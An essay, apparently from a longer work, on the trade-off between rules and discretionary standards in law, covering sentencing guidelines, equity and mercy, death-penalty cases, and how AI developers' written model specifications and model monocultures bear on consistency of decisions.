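The result also depends on how the office weighs the two kinds of error. If wrongly charging a tenant is twice as bad as wrongly excusing one, the rule scores 28 and even the worse officers score 26 under the standard, so the standard does slightly better.

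The rule's mistakes fall on the same kinds of tenant every time. A parent who spent the week at a child's bedside loses whichever officer opens the file. But a manager can find that mistake by reading the rule and correct it for everyone by adding a few words. If five of the 12 wrongly charged tenants were at a child's bedside, the amendment removes five errors from every hundred similar files. When errors are scattered under a standard, the manager has no wording to amend. In practice, some of the officers' errors would also follow a pattern, since an officer who dislikes clumsy letters can easily decide that their writers had no good reason.

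### When it pays to decide in advance

The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice between the two as a question of when to do the work. He explains that a rule typically takes more work to create, while a standard takes more work to apply, both for the official who decides a case and for people trying to figure out how to act. The better form therefore depends partly on how often a kind of case comes up. An office that sees the same excuse every week should think it through once and write a rule, but most of that effort would be wasted on an excuse that comes up once in ten years.

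Let F be the time it takes to write the rule and f the time for the standard, and let r and s be the time it takes to apply each of them to one file. After n files, the rule has taken less time if

F + nr < f + ns, or n > (F − f) / (s − r)

Suppose the rule takes 40 hours to write and five minutes to apply, and the standard takes two hours to write and 30 minutes to apply. The rule takes 38 more hours (2,280 minutes) to write but saves 25 minutes on each file, so it saves time overall from the 92nd file onward.

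Whether the standard is worth the extra time depends on how serious the errors are. Over 100 files, it takes about 42 hours longer to apply than the rule and, with the better officers, avoids six errors, or one for about every seven extra hours. An office might reasonably refuse to spend seven hours avoiding an error over a small late fee, but an immigration court should surely spend that much of a judge's time to avoid a wrong deportation.

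Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content a judge supplies after they act. The parent at the bedside can read the hospital rule, see that it won't help, and pay by phone. Under the standard, the parent has to guess what an officer will think.

He separates this from the question of how detailed a law should be, since a rule can have 40 exceptions and a standard can be crude. The hospital rule does poorly in the table largely because it is short. The office could write a longer rule that fits the cases better, but it would take more work to write and tenants would have more to read.

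Standards can also become rules. Once a court has held that a child's illness is a good reason, later judges can treat that as settled. However, *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several cases in which the US Supreme Court required lower courts to apply its standards without developing subsidiary rules. This lets judges decide each case on its own facts, but it removes one of the usual ways in which they come to agree.

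### The federal sentencing guidelines

In the car-crash experiment, judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the design couldn't show that the form of the law caused the difference. US federal sentencing is a larger test, because Congress moved the same courts from wide discretion towards rules, and the Supreme Court later restored some of that discretion.

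The federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge worked out an offence level from 1 to 43 and placed the defendant in one of six categories of criminal history. A table then gave a range in months, such as 33 to 41 for someone at level 20 with little or no record. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) found that the gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% before the guidelines to 11% in 1988–93. In months, it fell only from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. The guidelines seem to have made judges more uniform, though by less than their precision might suggest. The comparison leaves out pattern noise, so it may understate the change.

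In a 1992 article subtitled "The Problem Is Uniformity, Not Disparity", the law professor Stephen Schulhofer argued that the new federal sentencing system gave the same treatment to offenders who differed in ways that mattered. In drug cases, the offence level depended heavily on the weight of the drugs, so a courier could start from the same level as the person who owned the shipment. Measures of disparity between judges can't detect this fault, because they would show no disparity if every judge gave both the courier and the owner ten years.

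Sentencing for crack cocaine was a clearer case of a uniform mistake. Following a 1986 law, the guidelines treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Judges across the country applied that ratio until critics, including the commission that wrote the guidelines, persuaded Congress that it was too high. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to one in 2010.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants and reported in 2014 that sentencing disparities between judges had grown since the ruling. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got about 2.8 extra months in prison, and afterwards the difference was roughly twice that.

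More disparity doesn't necessarily mean more error. Some judges used their new freedom to give shorter sentences for crack, and if the old ratio was wrong, they made the courts less uniform but more accurate. Yang's figures don't show how many of the departures were improvements.

Prosecutors were also a source of disparity. Yang found that they didn't bring charges carrying mandatory minimum sentences uniformly in eligible cases, and appeared to choose them partly according to which judge had the case. A rule that binds the judge leaves the prosecutor's discretion in place, and may make it more important, because the charge then determines more of the sentence. A housing office with a strict late-fee rule could have a similar problem if the clerk who records the reason for lateness can choose what to record.

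### A precise order for every situation

Some lawyers expect machines to end the trade-off between rules and standards. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predict a new form of law, the micro-directive. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering every possible situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive the one command that applied. For example, a driver might see "58 mph" on the dashboard, calculated from the rain, traffic and tyre condition. This would replace a "65 mph" sign or a law requiring people to drive reasonably.

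Such an order would be as definite as a rule and could fit the case as closely as a standard. In Kaplow's terms, the machine would make very detailed rules easy to write and the applicable one easy to find. If that worked for late fees, officers would not disagree, and the office might make fewer errors than under either policy in the table.

The proposal, however, requires lawmakers to define the goal much more exactly than they usually do. A speed limit trades travel time against injuries. Legislators who disagree about that trade can all vote for "drive reasonably", but a machine can't calculate a limit of 58 mph until somebody decides how many minutes of delay are worth one injury avoided. Casey and Niblett could reply that lawmakers ought to settle such questions openly. That may be right, but the political argument then has to come first, and the federal judges' disagreement about the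 purpose of prison shows how hard that argument can be.

The machine also needs outcomes to learn from. Micro-directives look much more promising for traffic than for late fees or sentencing, because crash records can show which speeds are dangerous on a wet road, but no similar record shows which fees or sentences were right.

People would find it harder to check that the system treats like cases alike. If one driver gets a limit of 58 mph and the next gets 61, neither can tell whether the difference comes from worn tyres or a fault in the program. Under a general speed limit, a driver fined at 64 mph can show that the limit was 65. A finer catalogue puts fewer people in each category, so anyone comparing how they were treated learns less. An auditor with access to the program could change one input at a time and watch the result, as researchers do with language models, but the drivers couldn't.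 Voters also couldn't read millions of entries and object to the bad ones before they took effect.

### Written instructions for AI models

Companies that make language models have to choose between rules and standards when they specify how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's choice. According to the document, clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. Their drawback, which Schauer would recognise, is that they don't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal.

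Anthropic generally prefers judgment to firm rules. Its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, but the company came to think models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. It still has a few "hard constraints", such as a ban on giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. According to Askell and colleagues, firm rules make most sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to try to manipulate the model.

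One of the two reasons Askell and colleagues give for their general preference is that Claude is highly capable, so they trust it as one would trust an experienced professional, without a rigid checklist. That alone doesn't show that its decisions will be uniform. The federal judges of 1974 were experienced professionals, and their sentences for the same bank robber ranged from five to 18 years. But courts apply standards unevenly mostly because they have many judges. If one model answers everyone, that source of disagreement disappears, though the model's answers still vary between runs, wordings and versions.

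Anthropic's other reason, which has no close parallel in a housing office, is its belief that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can affect its wider character. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. On this view, an over-inclusive rule does harm beyond the cases it covers. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding of how training works, which better evidence could weaken or strengthen.

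OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defended including extensive explicit guidance, on the grounds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation and that specific guidance replaces many separate judgment calls, which reduces variation between similar requests. OpenAI also argued that even a very intelligent model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, it said, but doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values on which people disagree. Because the Model Spec is published, people who disagree with its trade-offs can at least object to specific passages.

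That version already mixed rules and standards. It had hard rules that users and developers couldn't override, defaults that they could override, and lists of considerations for grey areas, with worked examples to help models apply them consistently.

The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec moved further towards judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using context. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five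 core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change.

The change to OpenAI's Model Spec may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz thinks it still consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character, and that the two documents have, if anything, grown further apart.

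Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. This resembles a standard limited by a rule, since the model judges when to speak up but must leave the decision to the user.

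Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. If so, the examples will do little to make models consistent. Similarly, an example about a tenant who simply forgot to pay wouldn't help the officers decide the case of the child's bedside.

### Fifty-seven rules at once

Models often disagree about what written principles require. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which five models judged real conversations against 56 rules adapted from one of Anthropic's earlier constitutions. For 20 of the rules, the panel disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. This result may exaggerate how much individual models differ. If a single dissenter counts as disagreement, and each model independently departs from the usual reading 13% of the time,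 a panel of five will fail to be unanimous in about half of the scenarios, but any two of the models will disagree in only about 23%.

Courts can limit variation in how judges read a rule, because a higher court can overturn an unusual reading and bind the courts below it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that AI training has no comparable protection.

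Rules can also conflict with each other. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports five confirmed inconsistencies between rules of equal authority, found by searching 405 rules from a version of the Model Spec that still called the model "the assistant". For example, one rule requires the model to obey local law, and another requires it to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. These rules would conflict if a local law required the omission and also forbade the model to mention it.

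Checking rules two at a time doesn't find every conflict. Suppose the housing office adopts these:

1. Waive the fee for hospital patients with a clean payment record.
2. Charge anyone with more than three earlier late payments.
3. Treat all hospital patients the same.

An officer deciding about A and C can follow any two of these rules but not all three, because the first requires a waiver for A, the second requires a charge for C, and the third requires the same verdict for both. Checking all the rules together would in principle catch the conflict, but according to *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026), language models become less reliable at such checks as the number of statements grows.

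Liao and colleagues found a similar weakness when models apply rules to a case. Their melatonin example, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when checking one rule but missed it when checking 57, was part of a wider pattern. In another scenario, a user who feels "buzzed" asks about taking the wheel from a much drunker friend, and a chatbot urges the user to swap seats. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it found that the advice could do so. When it checked all 57 rules, it described the advice as encouraging safe behaviour and found no violation.

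The longer reading could sometimes be better. Lawyers interpret a clause in light of the whole statute, and a rule about preventing imminent harm might justify an exception to a rule about illegal behaviour. The melatonin case is harder to defend this way because the model's output cited no competing rule. It listed no major violations, and perhaps a minor concern about a missing safety disclaimer.

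When a verdict changed, the model was almost always more lenient with the long rulebook than with the single rule. Inconsistency grew with the size of the rulebook for every model tested. Liao and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers typically grade a model on one rule at a time and then expect it to follow all of them together.

Checking each rule separately would avoid the leniency but cause false alarms. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its separate checks, and the mistakes are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm for 68% of harmless replies. False alarms could also account for some of the growth in inconsistency, because a longer rulebook requires more checks, any of which can go wrong.

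Prompting the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably make them more consistent. Training the judge model further did, and so did rewriting the rules more clearly. A housing office that can't train its own model can still clarify its rules, though this limits how far it can improve a rule by adding exceptions. Clauses for the child's bedside and the bank error would make the policy fit the tenants better, but the longer policy might make the model apply every existing clause less strictly.

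## Equity, mercy and justice for the individual

No matter how many exceptions the housing office writes into its late-fee rule, the rule will eventually give the wrong result for some tenant. An officer might then depart from the rule to correct the error, out of compassion, or because every tenant has a right to a decision about their own case. Defenders of human judges often fail to distinguish these reasons, but only some of them conflict with treating like cases alike.

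### Equity and the lead ruler

In *Of equity*, a later chapter of the book in which he describes justice as proportion, Aristotle asks how equity can be good if it departs from the law. His answer runs roughly like this:

1. Every law is general.
2. On some matters, no general statement is correct in every case.
3. A lawmaker who has to legislate on such a matter chooses wording that is right for most cases, knowing that it will be wrong for some.
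4. When one of those cases comes up, the judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have done if present.

Aristotle attributes the gap to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. He compares the judge's decision to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

Equity doesn't conflict with treating like cases alike, just as a lead ruler takes the same curve on two stones of the same shape. If the officer waives the fee for a parent who spent the week at a child's bedside, because the board that wrote the hospital rule would have wanted that, she should waive it for the next such parent too. She departs from the rule's words, but to be consistent she only needs to describe the case in more detail than the rule does.

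Equity could also make verdicts harsher. The board would surely have excluded tenants who spent only an hour in hospital and could easily have paid that day. Yet judges mostly use equity to be lenient. In *Equity and Mercy*, Nussbaum (1993) explains that people face so many obstacles to obeying the law that a closer look at a case usually turns up more to mitigate the crime than to aggravate it. She wants judges to follow an offender's life closely, much as a reader follows a character's in a novel.

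In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because even when every detail counts against the offender, a judge has a reason not to exceed the penalty announced in advance. A tenant who relied on the hospital rule would have a similar complaint if the officer charged her anyway. But the harsher kind of equity isn't always regrettable. Scotland's High Court can punish obviously criminal acts that nobody has prosecuted before, and Tasioulas suggests that it may in effect have used this power in 1989 to make rape within marriage a crime.

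The fourth step is the hard one for a machine. A formula can't take account of what its author would have wanted in a case the author never foresaw. A language model can help, provided the file includes the detail about the child's bedside and the model interprets the fee's purpose correctly. The office would have to instruct it to correct the rule only in the tenant's favour. The model might also substitute its own judgment for the board's, a danger that OpenAI's Model Spec warns about.

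### The dilemma about mercy

Equity gives people what they deserve when a rule would not, whereas mercy is supposed to spare them some of the punishment they do deserve. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy set out a dilemma in which mercy looks either redundant or wrong. If an offender's circumstances mean that he deserves a lighter sentence, a judge who gives it is only being just. If they don't, the lighter sentence departs from justice, and anyone in the same position who gets the full term seems to have grounds for complaint. Ransome allows that mercy and justice may be irreconcilable in criminal law.

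One answer is that mercy is redundant because it is equity under another name. For centuries, the English law of murder didn't distinguish accidental killings from intentional ones, and the Crown used its prerogative of mercy to make the distinction. The philosopher Peter Geach called leniency in a deserving case like this "mere justice". It requires only a more precise description of the act, such as "killed someone by accident" instead of "killed someone". But equity doesn't cover everything that people call mercy. A robber who becomes gravely ill after the crime deserves as much punishment for it as before, yet England's Court of Appeal has held that serious illness can justify a shorter sentence as an act of mercy.

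Another answer is that mercy is like forgiving a debt. A creditor may demand repayment but doesn't have to, and can let off one poor debtor and not another. Like cases are then treated differently, but the second debtor has no claim to the creditor's money. This argument doesn't justify the same choice by a judge, who has a duty to punish the guilty, or by a housing officer, who is giving away the office's money.

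H. Scott Hestevold proposed that justice permits a range of sentences and a merciful judge picks a light one. If anything from three to seven years is just, a judge who gives three has done no injustice. Tasioulas objects that mercy sometimes means no punishment at all. The range would then have to extend down to zero for almost every crime, and the idea of deserved punishment would mean little. An offender who gets seven years from a sterner judge could also still complain of comparative injustice.

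Many philosophers think it is good for a judge to show mercy but never obligatory. On this view, a judge may spare one offender and punish another whose case is the same in every relevant respect, which conflicts with treating like cases alike. If judges show mercy 30% of the time, independently of one another, two offenders in identical positions will get different treatment 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

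The philosopher Ross Harrison concluded that the state should not grant mercy, because officials must be able to justify the content of their decisions. Tasioulas replies that a judge who spares someone for a good reason isn't irrational, even if there was an equally good reason to punish. That answers the charge of irrationality, but an offender who was refused mercy can still call the decision unfair. Comparing mercy to charity doesn't remove the unfairness, because donors have to choose when they can't afford to help everyone, whereas a judge who spares one offender can just as easily spare the next.

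Tasioulas thinks that mercy is normally a duty. He gives the example of a father who ignores a law requiring smoke detectors and loses his whole family in a fire they would probably have survived with a detector. On his view, punishment is meant to make offenders face what they have done, and this man is already overwhelmed by grief and remorse, so the full sentence would be needlessly cruel. Tasioulas accepts three other grounds for mercy: a terrible upbringing, severe pressure at the time of the crime (such as years of violence from a partner), and sincere repentance. The judge first works out what punishment the offence deserves and then considers whether any of these grounds calls for a lighter sentence.

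Murphy could object that a sentence lighter than justice requires is unjust, and that nobody should do what is unjust. Tasioulas answers that nobody should do what is cruel either, and that when justice and mercy conflict, the just sentence is to some extent cruel. So calling the lighter sentence unjust isn't enough to rule it out.

If mercy is a duty, two fathers bereaved in the same way should both receive it. The judge again needs a more detailed description of each case, this time including facts that have no bearing on what the crime deserves. A real conflict remains where neither justice nor mercy outweighs the other and the judge may rightly follow either. The sentence then depends on the judge's character, which Tasioulas finds troubling when so much is at stake. Legal rules could settle these cases, but they would force some judges to act against their deepest convictions.

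A machine with no convictions of its own could follow such rules without that drawback. A court could instruct it to consider all four grounds in every case, and offenders might then receive mercy more evenly than they do from judges. For Tasioulas, though, leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from concern for the offender. A machine may have no such concern, although the bereaved father might not mind if the sentence was shorter.

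A machine could imitate the permission to show mercy by sparing a random 30% of eligible offenders. Each would have the same chance, unlike offenders whose chances depend on how kind their judge is. But people who value mercy don't usually mean choosing offenders at random. The finding that sympathy left GPT-4o's verdicts unchanged in the war crimes appeal has little bearing on mercy, because the appeal concerned guilt, and Tasioulas gives mercy a role only in deciding the punishment.

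### The American death penalty cases

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court objected to death sentences that juries had imposed without standards to guide them. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence automatic for first-degree murder. The Court's decision in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) concerned two men sentenced to death under the new law.

According to the prosecution's evidence, James Woodson had been drinking heavily when Luby Waxton made him join a shop robbery by hitting him and threatening to kill him. Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout while Waxton shot the cashier dead. Both men were sentenced to death. Leonard Tucker, who had gone into the shop with Waxton and carried out the money, pleaded guilty to lesser offences, testified against the other two and got 20 to 30 years. Because the death sentence was automatic, the jury could not choose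 the punishment, but the prosecutor could still choose whom to make a deal with.

The Court overturned the death sentences by five votes to four. In the main opinion, three justices held that American juries and legislatures had long since rejected automatic death sentences. They also doubted that the law had removed the jury's discretion, because juries that thought death too harsh had often refused to convict, and the law gave them no standards for doing so. Finally, they objected that North Carolina had treated everyone convicted of the crime as part of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass", without considering each offender's character or the circumstances of the offence.

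Ohio tried a compromise under which a judge could spare a person convicted of aggravated murder from the death penalty only if the victim had helped bring about the crime, the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) was Sandra Lockett, aged 21. According to an accomplice, she had waited in the getaway car while others robbed a pawnshop. Nobody had planned to kill the pawnbroker, but he grabbed the gun and it went off. The man holding the gun avoided a death sentence by pleading guilty and testifying against Lockett.

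Ohio's list of mitigating factors did not include Lockett's minor role, her lack of a serious criminal record or a psychologist's favourable view of her prospects. The trial judge said he had "no alternative" to a death sentence, whether he liked the law or not. The U.S. Supreme Court set the sentence aside, and four justices held that, in all but the rarest capital cases, the sentencer must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. A majority of the Court adopted this position in *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the case of a 16-year-old whose judge had refused to consider his violent upbringing.

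Justice Harry Blackmun had dissented in *Woodson*, but he later accepted its demand for individual attention and came to think that no state could combine it with consistency. His chance to say so came in the case of Bruce Callins, who had killed a man for being too slow to hand over his wallet in a bar robbery, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Callins v. Collins*. When the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) refused to hear the appeal, Blackmun alone dissented. He argued roughly as follows:

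1. The Constitution requires states to impose the death penalty consistently.
2. It also requires the sentencer to consider everything about the defendant that might justify mercy, and to be free to act on it.
3. Rules strict enough to eliminate arbitrary sentences would prevent the sentencer from doing this.
4. Discretion wide enough to allow it would let arbitrary sentences back in.
5. So no state can impose the death penalty constitutionally.

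Blackmun wrote that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness." His main evidence for the fourth line was racial bias. A study in Georgia had allowed for about 230 other factors and found that the jury would probably have spared Warren McCleskey, a Black man, if his victim had been Black. Blackmun also rejected the compromise of using strict rules to narrow which murderers are eligible for death and then letting the sentencer choose freely within that group. He thought this would only reduce the number of people exposed to arbitrary sentencing.

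Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the Court's two requirements were incompatible, but he argued that at least one of them had to be wrong because the Constitution's text clearly permits the death penalty.

Giving each defendant full attention is logically compatible with consistency, since two defendants who were alike in every relevant respect could both get full attention and the same sentence. In practice, the more facts a jury may consider, the more room two juries have to disagree about how much each fact matters. Using a single consistent machine would avoid that disagreement, but the machine might consistently discriminate by the victim's race.

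Individual attention also makes consistency harder to check. Suppose that each relevant fact is present in half of all cases, independently of the others. One hundred defendants form 4,950 pairs. If only three facts count, about 619 of those pairs will match on all three, and anyone can compare their sentences. If ten facts count, only about five pairs will match, and if 20 count, there will almost certainly be none. An auditor would have to test altered case files instead, and a machine can decide hundreds of those but a jury can't.

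### More than a member of a class

*Woodson* illustrates a broader philosophical claim that officials owe each person more than treatment as a member of a class. Taken literally, this would rule out giving reasons. A judge who spares Woodson because Waxton threatened him is treating him as a member of the class of people who commit crimes under threat, and would have to spare the others too.

Philosophers have therefore looked for a more modest account of what it means to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that an official does this by using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. Benjamin Eidelson's 2013 account is based on autonomy. It requires the official to give reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and not to judge their likely choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose.

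Suppose the housing office asks Tenant F for a larger deposit because people in F's building usually pay late. If F has paid on time for ten years and the office ignores this, it fails by both accounts. If F is new to renting, the office may be able to rely on the neighbours' records under either account, as long as it has looked for better evidence and doesn't assume F is incapable of doing better. F could still reasonably resent paying for other people's habits, but that complaint seems to be about who should bear the cost of a risk, and paying more attention to F wouldn't resolve it.

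Neither account requires treating people differently when their cases really are alike. A machine could meet Lippert-Rasmussen's condition, perhaps more easily than a busy officer. Eidelson's condition is harder to apply to a machine because it depends on how the judge regards the person as well as on which facts enter the decision.

### Codified and equitable justice

The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman described a related choice in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). Under codified justice, officials try to decide in advance which facts will count, then apply the same scheme to everyone. Under equitable justice, judges also aim for consistent principles but are willing to depart from a general pattern when a case warrants it. Re and Solow-Niederman expected AI to push courts towards codified justice and to change what people value in a court.

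They wrote before today's language models, which don't need a box on a form for every fact. But their prediction could still come true because codified decisions are easier to check. An office worried about its model's consistency might give it three facts instead of the whole file.

Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, focus mainly on the standing of judges. They distinguish the dignity that every human being has, which no technology can reduce, from the dignity of a judge's office, which depends on public respect and on how well judges do their work. They fear that judges who rely on opaque software will lose the habit of reasoning for themselves and oversee its output instead. They want the software to explain its suggestions and a human judge to make the final decision after considering the defendant's circumstances.

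A defendant might accept a less dignified judge in exchange for a fairer sentence. Tamez and Symons reply that risk-assessment tools don't yet help enough to justify the loss of dignity, partly because risk scores anchor judges to retributivism, the view that offenders should get the punishment they deserve. This last claim is puzzling, since a prediction of future crime is more useful to a judge who wants to prevent crime than to one who wants to punish it. The bail studies also suggest larger benefits than Tamez and Symons acknowledge, at least for predictions.

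Tamez and Symons have a better argument about the defendant. Someone who can't find out the reasons for a decision can't contest it. If a machine sentenced Woodson without an explanation, he couldn't tell whether the sentence took Waxton's threat into account. Tamez and Symons acknowledge that juries don't explain their decisions either, but think people have grounds to trust the procedure and can hold a human being responsible for the result.

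Supporters of machines can reply that real officials often give individuals very little attention. An officer with half an hour for Tenant C's file may read only the latest letter and the payment record. A language model could read ten years of correspondence and find that illness had caused every late payment. Tamez and Symons themselves accept that software could point out evidence a judge would otherwise miss. This reply is strong on equity, because a single overlooked fact can change what a person deserves, and a hurried officer is more likely than a careful reader to miss it.

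The machine would still depend on someone having recorded the facts, as the psychologist did with Lockett's prospects.

Reading more helps less with mercy, at least when mercy depends on repentance. Tasioulas says that a judge who shows mercy relies partly on hope and on trust in people with strong reasons to deceive. Written remorse is especially easy to fake now that an offender can ask one language model to write the letter that another will assess. A judge at a hearing can at least ask a question the offender hasn't prepared for, though judges are also easily fooled.

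The housing office could let the model search each file for reasons to waive the fee and require an officer to meet the tenant before refusing a waiver. Tenants would get more individual attention than they do now, but some of the officers' old disagreements would affect the decisions.

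## When one consistent judge decides everywhere

Suppose the housing office's model does well and every other office in the country adopts it. Tenants in different towns then get the same treatment, but if the model misjudges parents who spent the week at a child's bedside, it does so in every town. This is a correlated error, one that several judges or decisions share because it has a common source.

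### Nine judges who err together

Correlated error is easiest to measure when several judges decide one case together. Suppose nine judges each propose a sentence for the same defendant and the court imposes the average. Each judge's error has mean zero and variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

1. The variance of the sum of n errors is the total of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances.
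2. Each variance is σ² and each covariance is ρσ², so the sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².
3. Taking the average divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n².

This gives

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With nine judges and σ = 2 years, the results are:

| Correlation between judges' errors | Variance of the average | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 years |
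| 0.6 | 2.58 | 1.61 years |
| 1 | 4 | 2 years |

At a correlation of 0.6, averaging even a thousand judges would leave a typical error of about 1.55 years, so nine judges already provide most of the available benefit. Any bias the judges share would add to this error, because averaging doesn't reduce it.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) makes a similar point about majority votes. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Nine jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If all nine always vote alike, the figure is 70%. If they all vote alike in 60% of cases and independently in the rest, it is 78%. Larger groups do worse when their members are usually wrong. Nine independent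 jurors who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority verdict only 27% of the time.

Language models on a panel seem to be far from independent of one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors left a panel of nine models with about as much information as two independent judges, and that the best single model outperformed the panel. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 would remove only 15% of the error variance, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. Some of the models' correlation was unavoidable, though, because when an unlikely event happens, every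 sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

### One judge for each case

In a housing office, and in most trial courts, a single judge decides each case, so there are no separate judgments to average. Correlation between different judges' errors has no effect on the expected number of errors. If ten offices each handle 100 late-fee files and get ten wrong, they make 100 errors in total whether they use ten different models or share one.

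Correlation does affect who suffers from the errors. Suppose ten files in each of ten offices come from parents who were at a child's bedside. If each office's model has a different blind spot, only one office wrongly charges those parents. If every office uses the model that wrongly charges them, they bear all 100 errors. Choosing one model for everyone is also riskier, because a good or bad choice affects every office. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar point about copies of one model, whose choices are highly correlated, so consistent mistakes compound.

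Concentrated errors do the most harm to people who need several chances. If three banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, only one good applicant in a thousand is rejected by all three. If the banks share a model, one in ten is. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far developers can reduce this risk when they have only one set of training data. Sometimes a model fails an applicant because of chance in the training process, and retraining it on the same data may help. But sometimes the data contain nobody like the applicant. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss the group about 37% of the time, and models can't learn about the group by retraining on that sample. A sample three times as large would miss it only 5% of the time.

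*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure this concentration. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, two systems that each fail 10% of people would both fail 1% by chance. If they both fail 5%, the measure is 5. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In the census data, the concentration was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so checking only for racial disparities would have missed much of it.

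Sharing a model did not always have this effect. In tests on photographs, systems built on a shared general-purpose model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch on the photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the shared model's much broader training kept it from learning the quirks of one small collection of photographs.

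### The case against monoculture

In a monoculture, one system makes all decisions of a given type. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a monoculture can be wrong even if none of its individual decisions is. They think an employer that hires only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the applicants it rejects, since they can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses software that applies the same foolish rule, those applicants are shut out of work, and an arbitrary rule can't justify that. Even a rule that serves employers well may not justify so much exclusion.

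Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models that are about equally accurate and choosing one at random for each decision. They argue that if errors will remain, it is better to spread them around than to concentrate them on the same people. But two identical applicants could then draw different models and get different answers. They accept this for hiring and lending, where they think nobody has a general right to have like cases treated alike. It is harder to accept in court, where a defendant can reasonably object to a longer sentence that depends on a random draw.

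Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, raise an objection based on accuracy. They prove that two firms can each be right to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still make worse hires together. In a small example, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the candidates correctly half the time and at random otherwise. A shared algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise.

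| What the firms use | Chance that one of them hires the good candidate |
|---|---|
| Each uses its own recruiter | 91.7% |
| Both use the shared algorithm | 90% |

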